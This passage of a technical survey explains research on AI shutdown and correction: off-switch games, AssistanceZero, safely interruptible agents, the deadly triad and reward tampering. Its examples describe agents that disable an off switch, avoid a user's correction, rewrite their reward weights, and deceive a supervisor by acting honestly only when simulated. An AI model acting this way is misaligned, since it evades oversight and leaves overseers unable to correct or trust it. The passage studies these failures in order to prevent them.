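If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected payoff is 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75, if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. The best plan therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though both players are rational and want the same thing.

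Giving the human more information, or letting the assistant communicate more, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Always deferring is optimal again if the assistant can report everything it observes, but Garber and colleagues prove that smaller increases in communication can reduce deference. Bypassing the human raises the expected payoff in these games, but Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, so a policy that maximizes it may not be what people want.

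Carey and Tom Everitt had earlier looked for conditions that rule out such failures. Their *Human Control* (2023) proves a shutdown guarantee for this kind of agent if the agent can infer the human's values, controls whether it shuts down, and knows everything the human observes, and if the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. These are strong conditions, and the first removes the uncertainty that the original argument relied on.

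*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the theory of rational choice behind the proof. It points out that free information is guaranteed to be worth having only if an agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefers to avoid free information, because evidence can mislead it. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow that it might update wrongly.

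Neth's other objection holds even for an agent that updates perfectly. A robot is considering booking a hotel for Alice, and it believes that her utility is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth

0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 − 0.1 · ε · 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

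This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The robot may mishear Alice, or she may be lying or mistaken about what she wants. With an error rate of 2%, the robot would be willing to hear her answer but not to be bound by it. If it heard "no", it would still book, because it would expect booking to be worth about 2.8.

Thorstad sees more promise in the approach, arguing that a request to shut down is credible evidence that something may go badly wrong, and that an agent should update strongly on it when a catastrophe is possible. A larger possible loss does make the robot defer to a less reliable human. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. The robot stops deferring when the human's error rate reaches 10%. If the bad outcome is worth −80, it defers until the error rate reaches about 47%. But this works only if the robot already gives the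 bad outcome enough probability and counts it as bad, which is the same problem Carey raised. Neth similarly argues that the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, but a correct prior over those preferences may be just as hard to specify.

### What replaces the robot's beliefs in a trained network

Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, obviously corresponds to a decision rule. Hudson adds that the off-switch result assumes an agent that already tries to maximize a human's utility, and that building such an agent is an open problem.

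Training can still produce deference without either. Suppose developers train a policy on many rounds of the example with +10 and −10, where the human is rational and the reward is the human's true utility. At first, the policy acts, defers and switches itself off a third of the time each. These actions earn average rewards of 2, 6 and 0, for an overall average of 8/3. With a learning rate of 1, the first policy gradient step raises the preference for deferring by 1.11 and lowers the preferences for acting by 0.22 and for switching off by 0.89. After enough steps, the policy almost always defers.

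This policy consists of three numbers, none of which is the probability that the plan is harmful. The 0.6 and the 0.4 describe only the mix of training rounds. So deferential behaviour does not show that a system has a probability distribution over human utility. A language model that shuts down when instructed to may likewise have learned only to follow instructions.

If the human starts to err half the time and the explicit robot has the correct error rate, it stops deferring, because acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 1. The trained policy keeps deferring until further training changes it. That makes it safer than a robot that underestimates people's reliability, but less useful when people are unreliable. A large network trained with many people and many kinds of plan might learn to adjust. Researchers could test this by varying the human's error rate and the stakes separately,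 and checking whether the network stops deferring near the thresholds the theory predicts. If it does, it acts as though it weighed these probabilities in the cases they tested.

Training reinforces deference only if the human's decisions depend on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if an agent in an ordinary MDP cannot learn more about an uncertain reward function, it can replace that function with its average and behave exactly as before. Similarly, if the simulated human approved plans at random, deferring would earn 1 on average and acting would earn 2, so training would reinforce acting.

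### AssistanceZero

Researchers call the wider family of such problems assistance games. For years they could solve only small ones, typically in gridworlds with a handful of possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made exact methods exponentially faster by using the fact that the human already knows the reward, and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the original off-switch results again for a robot whose uncertainty comes from a machine-learning model of people's preferences rather than a distribution specified by hand.

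In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) make the largest attempt to use assistance games with neural networks. They propose these games as an alternative to the usual training on human ratings, which they say can reward an assistant for fooling its raters and discourages it from asking clarifying questions.

The assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The person can see the house plan, but the assistant can't. Both move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, placing and breaking blocks. They share a reward of +1 for each change that brings the grid closer to the plan and −1 for each change that takes it further away. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work.

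Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, alongside a simulated human. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Its reward was a noisy signal because it also depended on the human's actions, and the clearest pattern early in training was that placing or breaking a block usually loses a point. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because it may give the assistant a reason to stop the human from acting.

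AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates the results of many possible sequences of moves. The search needs to know the reward for each action and what the human will do next, and both depend on the hidden plan. The network therefore has four outputs:

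- a policy;
- an estimate of future reward;
- a prediction of the plan, which gives a probability for each type of block in each cell;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The search uses these predictions to look ahead, and training moves the policy towards the actions the search rates highest. The results below are for houses that were not in the assistant's training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
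|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

A second comparison used a more realistic simulated human and baselines that imitate how developers train language models. One network learned to predict what a human builder would do next, and another received further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. Each built less than 3% of the house and saved the simulated human about five actions out of 245. AssistanceZero built 26% and saved 66 actions. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the network trained on the expert recordings and 4.0 for an expert human. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full training on human ratings, which is hard to apply to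 this task.

AssistanceZero keeps much of the explicit design, but it learns parts that the theory takes as given. The set of training houses replaces the written prior, and the plan predictor replaces exact updating. Developers train the predictor to give the true plan a high probability, so they need to know the true plan for every training house. The predictor tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty to keep its predictions more stable. Search replaces exact maximization during and after training, but the finished assistant performs just as well when it takes its actions directly from the policy. Developers can therefore use search to train a policy that then works without it. This doesn't show that the policy works without a belief about the goal, because the policy and the plan predictor share a network.

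The simulated human is also learned. Simulated humans trained purely to maximize reward built houses much faster than real people and predicted people's actions badly. The best simulated human combined search with imitation of five people in 18 recorded sessions. An assistant would learn to trust corrections too much if the simulated humans it trained with were more reliable than real people, and too little if they were more careless.

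The assistant responds to correction as the theory predicts. In one case, after it had built the walls too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks and the assistant broke the rest. Because the predicted plan is a separate output, researchers can check whether it changed after the correction, which they can't do with an ordinary policy. However, the game has no off switch, and the penalty for a wrong block is only one point. The experiment measures how helpful the assistant is, but doesn't test whether it would let somebody stop it when it was confident and the stakes were high.

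Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train language models this way. Developers would collect task descriptions and have one model play a user who wants a task done. The assistant would talk to this user without seeing the description, and another model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had succeeded. An assistant that fooled the user would still get a low score, and the assistant would have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear. The judge's score would replace human utility, so if the judge consistently scored some kind of task wrongly, the assistant would have little more reason to accept correction on it than Carey's robot with the flipped sign.

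## Interrupting a learner without teaching it to resist

The robot in the off-switch game infers why a person is reaching for the switch. Most learning systems don't, but interruptions can still change what they learn. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from its rewards will end up staying indoors. A robot could learn to disable its stop button in the same way.

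In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) use this example to introduce the problem, then prove which learning algorithms avoid it. They assume the reward function is already correct, so only the bias introduced by interruptions needs to be removed. Utility indifference removes a similar bias by adding compensatory rewards, whereas Orseau and Armstrong leave the rewards unchanged and rely on how the algorithm learns.

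### Interruption as an override

In their scheme, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff". The environment and the rewards stay the same, and the agent's history looks as though the agent had decided to stop. If π is the agent's own policy, the policy that actually controls its actions is

θ · I · π_INT + (1 − θ · I) · π

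Here I is a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether the current situation calls for an interruption, and π_INT is the policy that takes over. θ is the probability that the agent obeys when somebody presses the button. It starts below 1 because an override that always worked could prevent the agent from ever trying some actions, and it rises towards 1 over time.

An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task despite interruptions during learning. This has to hold for every choice of I and π_INT, under some schedule that takes θ to 1. Such an agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. It also has no reason to protect the button, so it would cross a tile that disabled the button if the tile were on the shortest route to its goal.

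Orseau and Armstrong give an example of what this rules out, with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, action a again gives a reward of 1, but an interruption can force the agent to take action b, which gives a reward of 0.

Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Staying in state 1 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Now suppose that an override takes effect in state 2 at least half the time. The agent that always chooses a still gets 1 on the first step, but it averages at most 0.5 on the second. Even if it got 1 on every later step, its plan would be worth only

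1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1.75

The true value is lower, because interruptions affect later steps too. Staying in state 1 is still worth 1.8, so an agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives will avoid state 2. A safely interruptible agent has to keep choosing action a and accept the lower reward.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning updates each entry in its table using the best entry in the next state. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the entry for the action that the agent takes next:

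Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa is on-policy, which means that it learns the value of the behaviour it actually follows, interruptions included. Q-learning is off-policy: it can learn the value of the best behaviour while following another. In the example, once overrides in state 2 almost always take effect, the two algorithms give state 1 these values:

| | Action a (go to state 2) | Action b (stay) | Choice |
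|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 | a |
| Sarsa | at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.8 | b |

When an interruption forces b in state 2, Q-learning lowers only the entry for b. The entry for a stays at 2, and Q-learning uses that entry to estimate the value of entering state 2. Sarsa uses the entry for b, which is at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They then fix Sarsa with one change and call the result Safe Sarsa. Its update takes the action a′ from the agent's own policy, even when the override forces a different action. In state 2 that policy would nearly always pick a, so Safe Sarsa learns the same values as Q-learning.

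### What the proof needs

The theorems for both algorithms need the conditions under which ordinary Q-learning converges: unlimited updates for every state and action, and shrinking step sizes (which must add up to infinity while their squares do not). They add two more:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and rewards are bounded.
- Random exploration fades out, and θ rises to 1 slowly enough that the agent still tries every action without limit.

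In one schedule that satisfies the last condition, the agent explores at random with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and an override takes effect with probability 1 − 1/√n. If somebody presses the button on every visit, the chance that the agent explores without being overridden is 1/n. These chances add up to infinity, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. But with two actions, a million visits produce on average only about seven exploratory trials of each that aren't overridden.

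The button is also unreliable at first. Under this schedule, it works 90% of the time on the hundredth visit to a state and 99% of the time on the ten-thousandth. Another permitted schedule, 1 − 1/log t, where t is the total number of steps, reaches 99% only after about 10^43 steps. Few operators would accept an emergency stop that fails most often early in training, when the agent is least predictable. But these schedules allow for the worst case, so an operator who seldom presses the button could raise θ much faster.

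Requiring that the agent can always return to any state excludes irreversible accidents, which are a main reason for wanting a stop button. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the result without this requirement, for an idealized learner in any deterministic, computable environment. No computer could run this learner, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can easily be made safely interruptible.

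### Tests on small networks

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the prediction on neural networks. Their agent crosses a small warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. The direct route passes through a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A longer route crosses a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns more reward on average. A separate safety score, which the agent never sees, counts only uninterrupted episodes, so the direct route scores higher on it.

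The two learners were A2C, a policy gradient method, and Rainbow, a version of deep Q-learning. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. Each learner's network had two hidden layers of 100 units. Leike and colleagues trained each agent for one million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C was sometimes unstable. Rainbow ignored the button, as the theory predicts, but A2C learned to press it.

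Rainbow passed only after a change to its code. When the interruption held the agent in place, the agent might propose "left", towards the goal, while the override executed "up". If the update credits the result to "left", the network learns that moving left from that tile often fails, even though the interruption caused the failure. Leike and colleagues changed the update to use the executed action, so the network learned only that "up" leaves the agent where it is. They also turned off Rainbow's multi-step returns, which add up several actual rewards before using an estimate, because these make the learning partly on-policy.

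Rainbow's success is encouraging because the experiment didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The learner used a network, and the chance of interruption stayed at one half. But the test used only one small map with a single interruption tile, so the network had little opportunity to confuse interrupted situations with others.

In another gridworld, ignoring such changes lowered the agent's score. The agent can drink whisky on its way to a pot of gold. The whisky is worth 5 points and the gold 50, but after drinking, the agent moves at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because it had learned to value drinking as if it could still walk straight to the gold afterwards. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa update, it learned to walk around the whisky and scored higher. An algorithm that learns as though its chosen actions will always be carried out won't resist an operator,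 but it also won't avoid damaging itself.

Richard Möhn compared Q-learning and Sarsa on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with an interruption whenever the cart went too far right. In the revised write-up, he reports "more questions than answers". The interruptions ended the episode instead of overriding an action, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

### Which action the update uses

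Leike and colleagues attributed their results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this difference isn't the deciding factor. They prove that, under any rule that changes an agent's actions before they take effect, Q-learning still converges to the best policy for the unmodified environment. So does a Sarsa variant they call Virtual Sarsa, which makes the same change as Safe Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, but it ignores the modifications because its updates use the action the agent's own policy would choose.

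They tested these two algorithms along with ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward. All four stored their values or preferences in tables. The tests included versions of the off-switch and whisky gridworlds and a task with a supervisor. In that task, the agent can do a job in a simulation or in reality, and can complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest work earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before any real job, the supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the job, with a penalty of 3.

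| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to exploit the real job and gets stopped |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Tries to exploit the real job and gets stopped |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Exploits the simulation, where nobody checks |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Behaves honestly in the simulation, then exploits the real job |

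Under the supervisor, each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy received the most reward by deceiving the supervisor. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa received the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they may be the best choice because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious.

No algorithm passed both the off-switch and the whisky tests, but designers can make an agent pass both if they decide in advance which changes to its actions it should ignore. If the update uses the action the agent proposed, the agent treats the change as part of the environment and learns to avoid it, whereas Q-learning ignores the change if the update uses the executed action. Designers could therefore record proposed actions after the agent drinks whisky and executed actions when an operator steps in. The code change to Rainbow was a choice of this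 kind.

Policy gradient methods are harder to classify. Their formula assumes that the policy's own probabilities determine which actions the agent takes, which is no longer true when an override changes the action. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, on a task that mostly executed whichever actions the policy made least probable. The three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The evolution strategy learned to prefer the worst action and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa ignored the reversal and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the modification nor exploited it. Langlois and Everitt leave what it converges to for future work.

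### Several learners and an adversary

When several agents learn together, interrupting one of them can change what the others learn. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, who rides in the front car, often takes control and brakes, except when Bob's car is close behind and might hit him. Adam's braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow so closely that Adam is afraid to brake, though he still can.

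In a multi-agent system, an agent usually cannot reach an optimal policy that is independent of what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues use a different definition of safe interruptibility. It requires that interruptions leave enough exploration and don't change how an agent updates its values after a given action. Q-learners that observe every agent's actions meet this definition, because the combined action determines the reward, but Q-learners that observe only their own actions don't. Suppose two agents each get a reward of 1 when they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If interruptions keep forcing the second agent to choose action 1, the first agent learns that action 0 gives a low reward, and it can't observe the second agent's actions that cause this.

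The solution is to tell every agent whenever any of them is interrupted and to delete those steps from the training data. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works if interruptions depend on the situation and not on what happens next. Otherwise, the deletion itself biases the data. Suppose a shortcut fails half the time and a supervisor steps in just before each failure. Deleting the interrupted attempts leaves only successes, so the shortcut looks safe. A developer who discards interrupted episodes when training a language model could have the same problem.

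The proofs still assume a learner that stores its values in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push it into.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* also assumes that the agent perceives its situation correctly. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi et al., 2018) adds an adversary who can falsify the agent's observations, and situations in which nobody can interrupt the agent. For example, false traffic reports might lure a self-driving car onto a remote road. A car that always takes the route that seems best is easy to trap, so some randomness should remain after training. This randomness makes the car less likely to follow the optimal policy, but the original definition of safe interruptibility requires the agent to follow that policy in the limit.

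### Why convergence can fail in a network

The theorem for Q-learning relies on the table entry for action *a* not changing when an interruption forces action *b*. In a neural network, the estimates for the two actions share parameters, so lowering one may lower the other. Shared parameters can also prevent the estimates from converging.

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain this with an example that has a single weight w. The estimated value of one state is w and that of the next is 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. An update moves the first state's estimate towards the discounted estimate for the next state, which changes w in proportion to

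γ · 2w − w = (2γ − 1) · w

If γ is above 0.5, this moves w away from 0. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update and is about 2,200 times as large after 100 updates. Updating the second state would pull w back down. An on-policy learner would make enough of those updates because it would keep visiting the second state, but a learner that draws its updates from other behaviour may not.

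A better-known counterexample, published by Leemon Baird in 1995, shows that having too few weights is not the cause. One common version has seven states and eight weights. The estimated value of state i is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six states, and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh. All rewards are 0, so setting every weight to 0 gives the right answer. The learner evaluates a policy that always moves to the seventh state, but its training data cover all seven states equally.

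Suppose that w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, with a discount factor of 0.99. The first six estimates are then each 3, and the seventh is 12. Since each of the first six states leads to the seventh, their updates move their estimates toward 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 and raise w₈. The seventh state's update lowers w₈ only slightly. After one update per state with a step size of 0.01, the first six estimates have risen from 3 to about 3.89 and the seventh from 12 to about 13.06. The true values are all 0, and further rounds make the estimates grow without limit.

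Divergence of this kind can occur when a learner combines function approximation, off-policy learning, and bootstrapping (updating one estimate towards another). Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the deadly triad. Tabular Q-learning has the last two, and a neural network adds the first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places deep Q-learning "near the deadly triad".

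This complicates safe interruptibility, which requires the agent to learn about uninterrupted behaviour from interrupted experience. As the override becomes more reliable, the agent less often observes what happens without it. Safe Sarsa has the same difficulty because it evaluates the agent's own policy on data that the override helped to produce.

The triad is less harmful in practice than the counterexamples suggest. van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With the plain Q-learning update, estimates exceeded that limit in 61% of runs. They often passed a million and then typically fell back to plausible levels, and no run diverged without bound. But while an agent's estimates are wrong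 by a factor of 10,000, it may prefer the wrong action, and the theorem doesn't cover its behaviour during that time.

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that multi-step returns made learning more stable, because the learner relies less on its own estimates. Leike and colleagues had turned these returns off, and found that with three-step returns the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The same setting would presumably make an agent more sensitive to interruptions, so this way of stabilizing learning would conflict with interruptibility.

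### Policy gradients without an objective

A2C's behaviour in the off-switch test shows that policy gradient methods can learn to avoid interruptions. Theorists trying to prove what such a learner does under interruption would like to identify the quantity its training maximizes, but a common form of the method may not maximize any quantity.

When rewards are discounted, the exact gradient multiplies the update from step t by γᵗ, so later steps count for less. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) found that all eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including A2C and PPO, leave this weight out. They also proved that, without it, the basic update need not be the gradient of any function.

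Their proof uses two states and two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. In the first state, the agent reaches the second with probability σ(θ₁), and otherwise the episode ends. In the second state, it earns 1 with probability σ(θ₂). Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and σ′ is its slope. Without the weight, the average updates are

F₁ = γ · σ′(θ₁) · σ(θ₂)

F₂ = σ(θ₁) · σ′(θ₂)

If F₁ and F₂ were the partial derivatives of a single function, the rate at which F₁ changes with θ₂ would equal the rate at which F₂ changes with θ₁, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The first rate is γ · σ′(θ₁) · σ′(θ₂), and the second is the same expression without γ. They differ whenever γ is below 1, so training isn't gradient ascent on any function, and the usual convergence proofs for gradient ascent don't apply.

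The update can even lead to the worst possible policy. In another example, one parameter controls the choice between two actions in every state, and γ is 0, so only immediate rewards count. In the first state, the good action gives a reward of 1 and the bad one gives −1. In the second state, the good action gives −2 and leads to a later reward of 100, while the bad one gives 2 and leads to −100. The immediate rewards differ more in the second state, so its update outweighs the first state's, and the agent learns to choose the bad action everywhere. Its total reward is −99, when it could have been 99. This policy is also the worst possible under the discounted objective, which counts only the first reward. With a separate parameter for each state, the agent would at least have learned the good action in the first state.

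Nota and Thomas note that their theorem covers the basic update, while complete algorithms such as PPO add other terms and reuse old data. These methods also work well in practice, for reasons nobody fully understands. The missing weight makes no difference when γ = 1, and developers often train language models without discounting. For those models, the more serious obstacle is that the policy gradient is computed from the rewards they actually receive, including when they are interrupted.

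### Larger systems

No one appears to have published a test of safe interruptibility on a language model. The shutdown experiments that Thorstad describes measured whether trained models resist shutdown, not whether interruptions during training taught them to resist. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, interrupt only one during training, and compare how often each avoids interruption when it has the chance.

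Recent work on larger agents mostly studies what happens after an interruption. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulates drones whose networks carry a memory from one step to the next. When a pilot or a safety system takes over, the memory fills with the results of manoeuvres that the network did not choose, and the drone is more likely to collide once it regains control. The best of three networks redesigned to account for interruptions cut these collisions by 74% without flying worse when nobody intervened. This problem can't arise in the tabular proofs, because the agent there needs only the current state to choose well. A language model is more like the drone, since the text of an interruption usually stays in its context.

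*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) uses "interruptible" in another sense. It tests six language models as web agents whose users add to, revise or withdraw a request partway through a task. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions, a failure that doesn't require any incentive to resist interruption.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown and override controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and that the agent cannot tamper with. Such a control can work from the first day, whereas the theorem holds only if the button sometimes fails. But using an external control leaves open what the model learns if developers then train it on the interrupted episodes.

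## Preventing an agent from tampering with its reward

Safe interruptibility covers cases where an operator overrides the agent's actions but doesn't change its rewards. An agent may also be able to change its rewards. A reward function is usually a computer program, and a capable agent might edit the program, influence the people who update it, or cover the camera that supplies its input. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains by pressing a button kept pressing it and forgot to eat and sleep.

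*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term reward tampering for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, such as a cleaning robot rewriting its reward function. The term excludes gaming, in which the agent leaves that process alone and finds some unintended behaviour that scores well, such as sweeping dirt under a rug.

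### Two weights on a board

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there but no rocks. Two numbers stored on the board determine the reward at each step:

reward = w_d · (diamonds in the goal area) + w_r · (rocks in the goal area)

The right values are w_d = 1 and w_r = −1, but they start out reversed. When the agent steps on the tile that holds a weight, that weight flips between −1 and 1. When the agent passes the user's tile, the user corrects both weights.

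On a simplified board with one rock and one diamond, an agent that maximizes the reward it will receive avoids the user and flips the diamond's weight, w_d, to 1. Both weights are then 1, so it delivers both objects and receives a reward of 2 per step. If it had let the user correct the weights, it could have earned at most 1 per step, by delivering only the diamond. By the user's standard, delivering both objects is worth 0.

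### Reading the incentive off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares mark the agent's decisions, diamond shapes mark the quantities it maximizes, and circles mark everything else. An arrow means that one thing can influence another, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. One step of the example contains two paths from the action to the reward:

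action → board → reward

action → next reward function → reward

An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. It can therefore have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a causal path from one of its decisions to its reward. Here, the board and the next reward function both lie on such paths. The user wants the agent to earn reward by influencing the board, and tampering means influencing the reward function instead.

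A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may influence another. For example, if the reward function gave every state the maximum score, the second path would still exist, but the agent would gain nothing by tampering.

The remedy cuts the second path by changing what the agent maximizes. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code, and Everitt and colleagues call it current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function). Let S_t be the state at time t, Θ_t the reward function in place at that time, and k the present. An ordinary agent maximizes the first of these sums, and a current-RF agent maximizes the second:

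R(S_k+1; Θ_k+1) + R(S_k+2; Θ_k+2) + …

R(S_k+1; Θ_k) + R(S_k+2; Θ_k) + …

The second agent judges every future state by the reward function it has now, which its next action can't change. Under the starting weights, flipping w_d and delivering both objects is worth 1 − 1 = 0, while delivering only the rock is worth 1, so flipping the weight no longer helps.

A longer path remains if the agent acts more than once:

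action → next reward function → next action → later board → reward

If the user corrects the weights, the agent will start to deliver diamonds, which its present reward function counts as a loss. An agent that foresees this change in its own behaviour has a reason to avoid the user. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present function would guide all its future actions. This agent doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction on its way to the rock and goes for the diamond instead.

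| What the agent maximizes | What it does | Reward received per step | Reward the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future rewards as received | Flips w_d, avoids the user, delivers both | 2 | 0 |
| Present function, foreseeing its own changes | Avoids the user, delivers the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Present function, ignoring its own changes | Passes the user, delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

Neither current-RF agent tampers with the weights directly, but only the one that ignores future changes to itself accepts correction. That agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, so designers have to decide whether accepting correction or protecting the reward function matters more. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa naturally foresee such changes to the agent, while Q-learning naturally ignores them.

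These results rest on assumptions shown as missing arrows in the diagram. The reward function may affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also score only states of the world, not the reward functions that the agent may have later. For the agent that foresees its own changes, the function must carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

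Another solution lets the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent treats corrections as evidence about a fixed intended reward function. It can't change that function, so under similar assumptions its only incentive to influence corrections is to make them more informative. In the example, it goes straight to the user. But the same incentive might also lead it to interrogate the user by force. The agent also never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to specify how corrections relate to that reward. A specification that assumes a roughly rational user doesn't cover corrections that the agent has corrupted.

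In a variant that avoids that specification, the agent predicts which reward function it would have had under a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then maximizes that function. The agent may ignore a correction from the user if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

### The step that needs a planner

In current-RF optimization, the agent chooses an action by simulating several futures, scoring each with a stored reward function and picking the best. AssistanceZero's search is fairly close to this, since it scores simulated moves by its current prediction of the house plan. A policy trained by policy gradient may have no stored reward function.

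Suppose that 10% of the time such a policy flips w_d and delivers both objects, earning a reward of 2, and that it otherwise earns 1. The average reward is 1.1, so the policy gradient raises the preference for flipping in proportion to 0.1 × (2 − 1.1) = 0.09. Training therefore makes tampering more common without any part of the system comparing plans or predicting rewards.

Developers can apply the idea to training by recording each episode and scoring it with a saved copy of the reward function that the agent can't reach. Scored with the starting weights, an episode with flipping and both objects earns 0 and one with only the rock earns 1, so training discourages flipping. This scoring determines what training reinforces, but not what the network will pursue when it acts. Everitt and colleagues leave that question out of their analysis, which covers only whether the training objective is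 the right one.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

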